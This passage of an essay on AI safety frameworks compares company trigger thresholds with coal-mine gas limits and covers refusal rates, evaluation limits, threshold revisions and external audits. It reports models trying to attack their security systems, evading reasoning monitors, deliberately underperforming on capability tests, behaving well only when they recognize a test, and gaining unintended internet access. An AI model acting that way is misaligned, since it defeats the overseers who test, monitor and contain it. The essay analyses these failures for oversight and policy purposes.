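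The published results are encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As a protection layer, that refusal rate would reduce risk by a factor of about 12. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the refusal rate for forbidden requests should be higher in ordinary use, but determined attackers also make difficult requests. OpenAI adds other layers, such as classifiers and account checks, but several of these are also trained models, so they may share some failures.

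Another experiment tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The announcement does not include the number of tests. About 300 tests without a failure would show a failure rate below 1 in 100, by the formula used for the staged leaks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also reports a step backwards in monitoring, one of the main safeguards. Monitors partly rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did, and it sometimes avoided detection in tests where researchers pushed it to. This makes monitoring less reliable, even though the release needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI points out that Astra breaks security rules less often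 than Sol when nobody pushes it.

OpenAI soon halted work again after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, which the company had not intended. It stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company has also built a central control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. Almost all of the delay in stopping a model now comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

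Reactions to the August pause were mixed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, John Strand, who owns a security company, said that AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves. Nick Mo, who runs another, said that attackers already use freely downloadable models with similar abilities. If he is right, a pause at one company protects less than the company assumed in its framework, though it still prevents accidents in its own laboratories.

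### Measuring ability

Tests of a general-purpose model's abilities fall short of a gas meter in several ways.

Engineers cannot list every use of a general-purpose model, so they cannot define operating conditions as they did for the weld inspector. The companies narrow the problem by testing for a few dangerous abilities, but the descriptions of those abilities leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's first threshold refers to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and two competent teams could disagree about whether a given model meets that description.

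A new model's abilities may also jump from well below a threshold to above it between one test and the next, which leaves less time to prepare than a steady rise would. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer so that a warning would come well before the threshold. The 2024 version no longer fixed the buffer's size because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large it should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

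Unlike reading a gas meter, testing a model can also cause an accident. A test of hacking ability has to let the model hack something, and the Hugging Face break-in came out of such a test. Testers therefore have to choose containment that suits the ability the model might have, before they have measured it.

Another difference is that some models show signs of recognizing tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, as reporting more signs of this than before. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. A run of 3,000 tests without a failure would normally show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Here only the 300 tests the model didn't recognize are evidence of its behaviour in real use, so the run shows only that the rate is below 1 in 100. In practice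 nobody knows what share of tests a model recognizes, so nobody can make this correction.

The same problem affects tests of ability, because a model that deliberately did badly would stay below the threshold. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly without being detected when researchers pushed it to. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, and a company should not return to weaker safeguards because of low scores alone. More realistic tests help. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's programming work, and monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour as with Sol.

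Anthropic does give a number for one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for progress to double in speed, plausibly because of that automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the combined factor would be 9 × 9 = 81.

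In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the policy's example, that corresponds to a yearly factor of about 76, compared with 81 for a factor of 2. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

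On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, and it resembles Cliff's advice to prepare early when readings are heading for a trigger. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" at a point when a mine's plan would already require someone to act.

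### Companies that revise their own triggers

Some coal mines held meetings to raise a trigger level when gas readings approached it. AI companies also write their own triggers and can change them. Anthropic's list of versions (2026) and the changelog in its policy let readers compare the dates of its revisions with events at the time.

| Date | Change | Situation | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
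| 14 May 2025 | The Level 3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later | The dangers in question do not depend much on such insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | The general promise to pause disappears | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it increasingly difficult to rule out its AI research threshold | One company's pause could leave the least careful developers in front |
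| 8 July 2026 | AI that greatly speeds up research does not meet the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | METR thinks the models of 15 July may have crossed the threshold | The threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself |

The timing does not prove a bad motive. People often discover a rule is unclear only when they have to apply it, and Anthropic published each change with an explanation, which the mines did not do. Anthropic also still declared the threshold met four months after the July revision. But all three changes made the policy less demanding in some respect shortly before or after it would have mattered.

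The February change was the largest. In the policy, Anthropic argues that it cannot specify in advance which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will be enough, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

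Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. He gave Anthropic credit for openly admitting the change. In a second post, he described the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change any part of it and everything depends on trust.

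Anthropic is probably right that a detailed list of safeguards written in 2023 would have aged badly, but that is a better reason to update the list than to drop the pause. The argument about competitors is stronger, but a company can apply it to almost any inconvenient rule, so it needs limits. The current policy limits it by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, to explicitly approve any decision to go ahead that depends largely on comparisons with competitors.

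Cliff wanted mines to review their triggers while conditions were normal. AI companies have no such period, because each model is more capable than the last. They could instead assess any model already in testing under both the old and new versions of their policy, and publish both results. Anthropic could have done this in July without delaying its revision.

OpenAI has changed its framework less often. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) justified version 2 as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework again to cover training as well as release. It had already applied safeguards that went beyond the written framework. Strengthening safeguards before updating the text is better than relaxing a rule just before it applies.

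### Outside checks

METR's review gave an outsider access to evidence that Anthropic did not publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had seen unreleased models' scores and interviewed researchers. Anthropic removed much of this information from the published version, partly because it could help others speed up AI development. METR could still say publicly that it thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed.

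Under its current policy, Anthropic must commission an outside review whenever a report covers models above the AI research threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company. They can publish disagreements but cannot delay a model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start without them. The commitments are voluntary, but auditors could still determine whether a company followed its own plan, which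 outsiders could not easily do in the Astra case.

European law has more force. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This compute threshold serves as a filter, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Developers of such models have additional duties, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices comply with these duties and with a similar Californian law. The Next Web (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

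These powers let someone other than the developer enforce a halt, as the mines inspectorate could at Grosvenor. It is less clear whether they cover a model before release. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.
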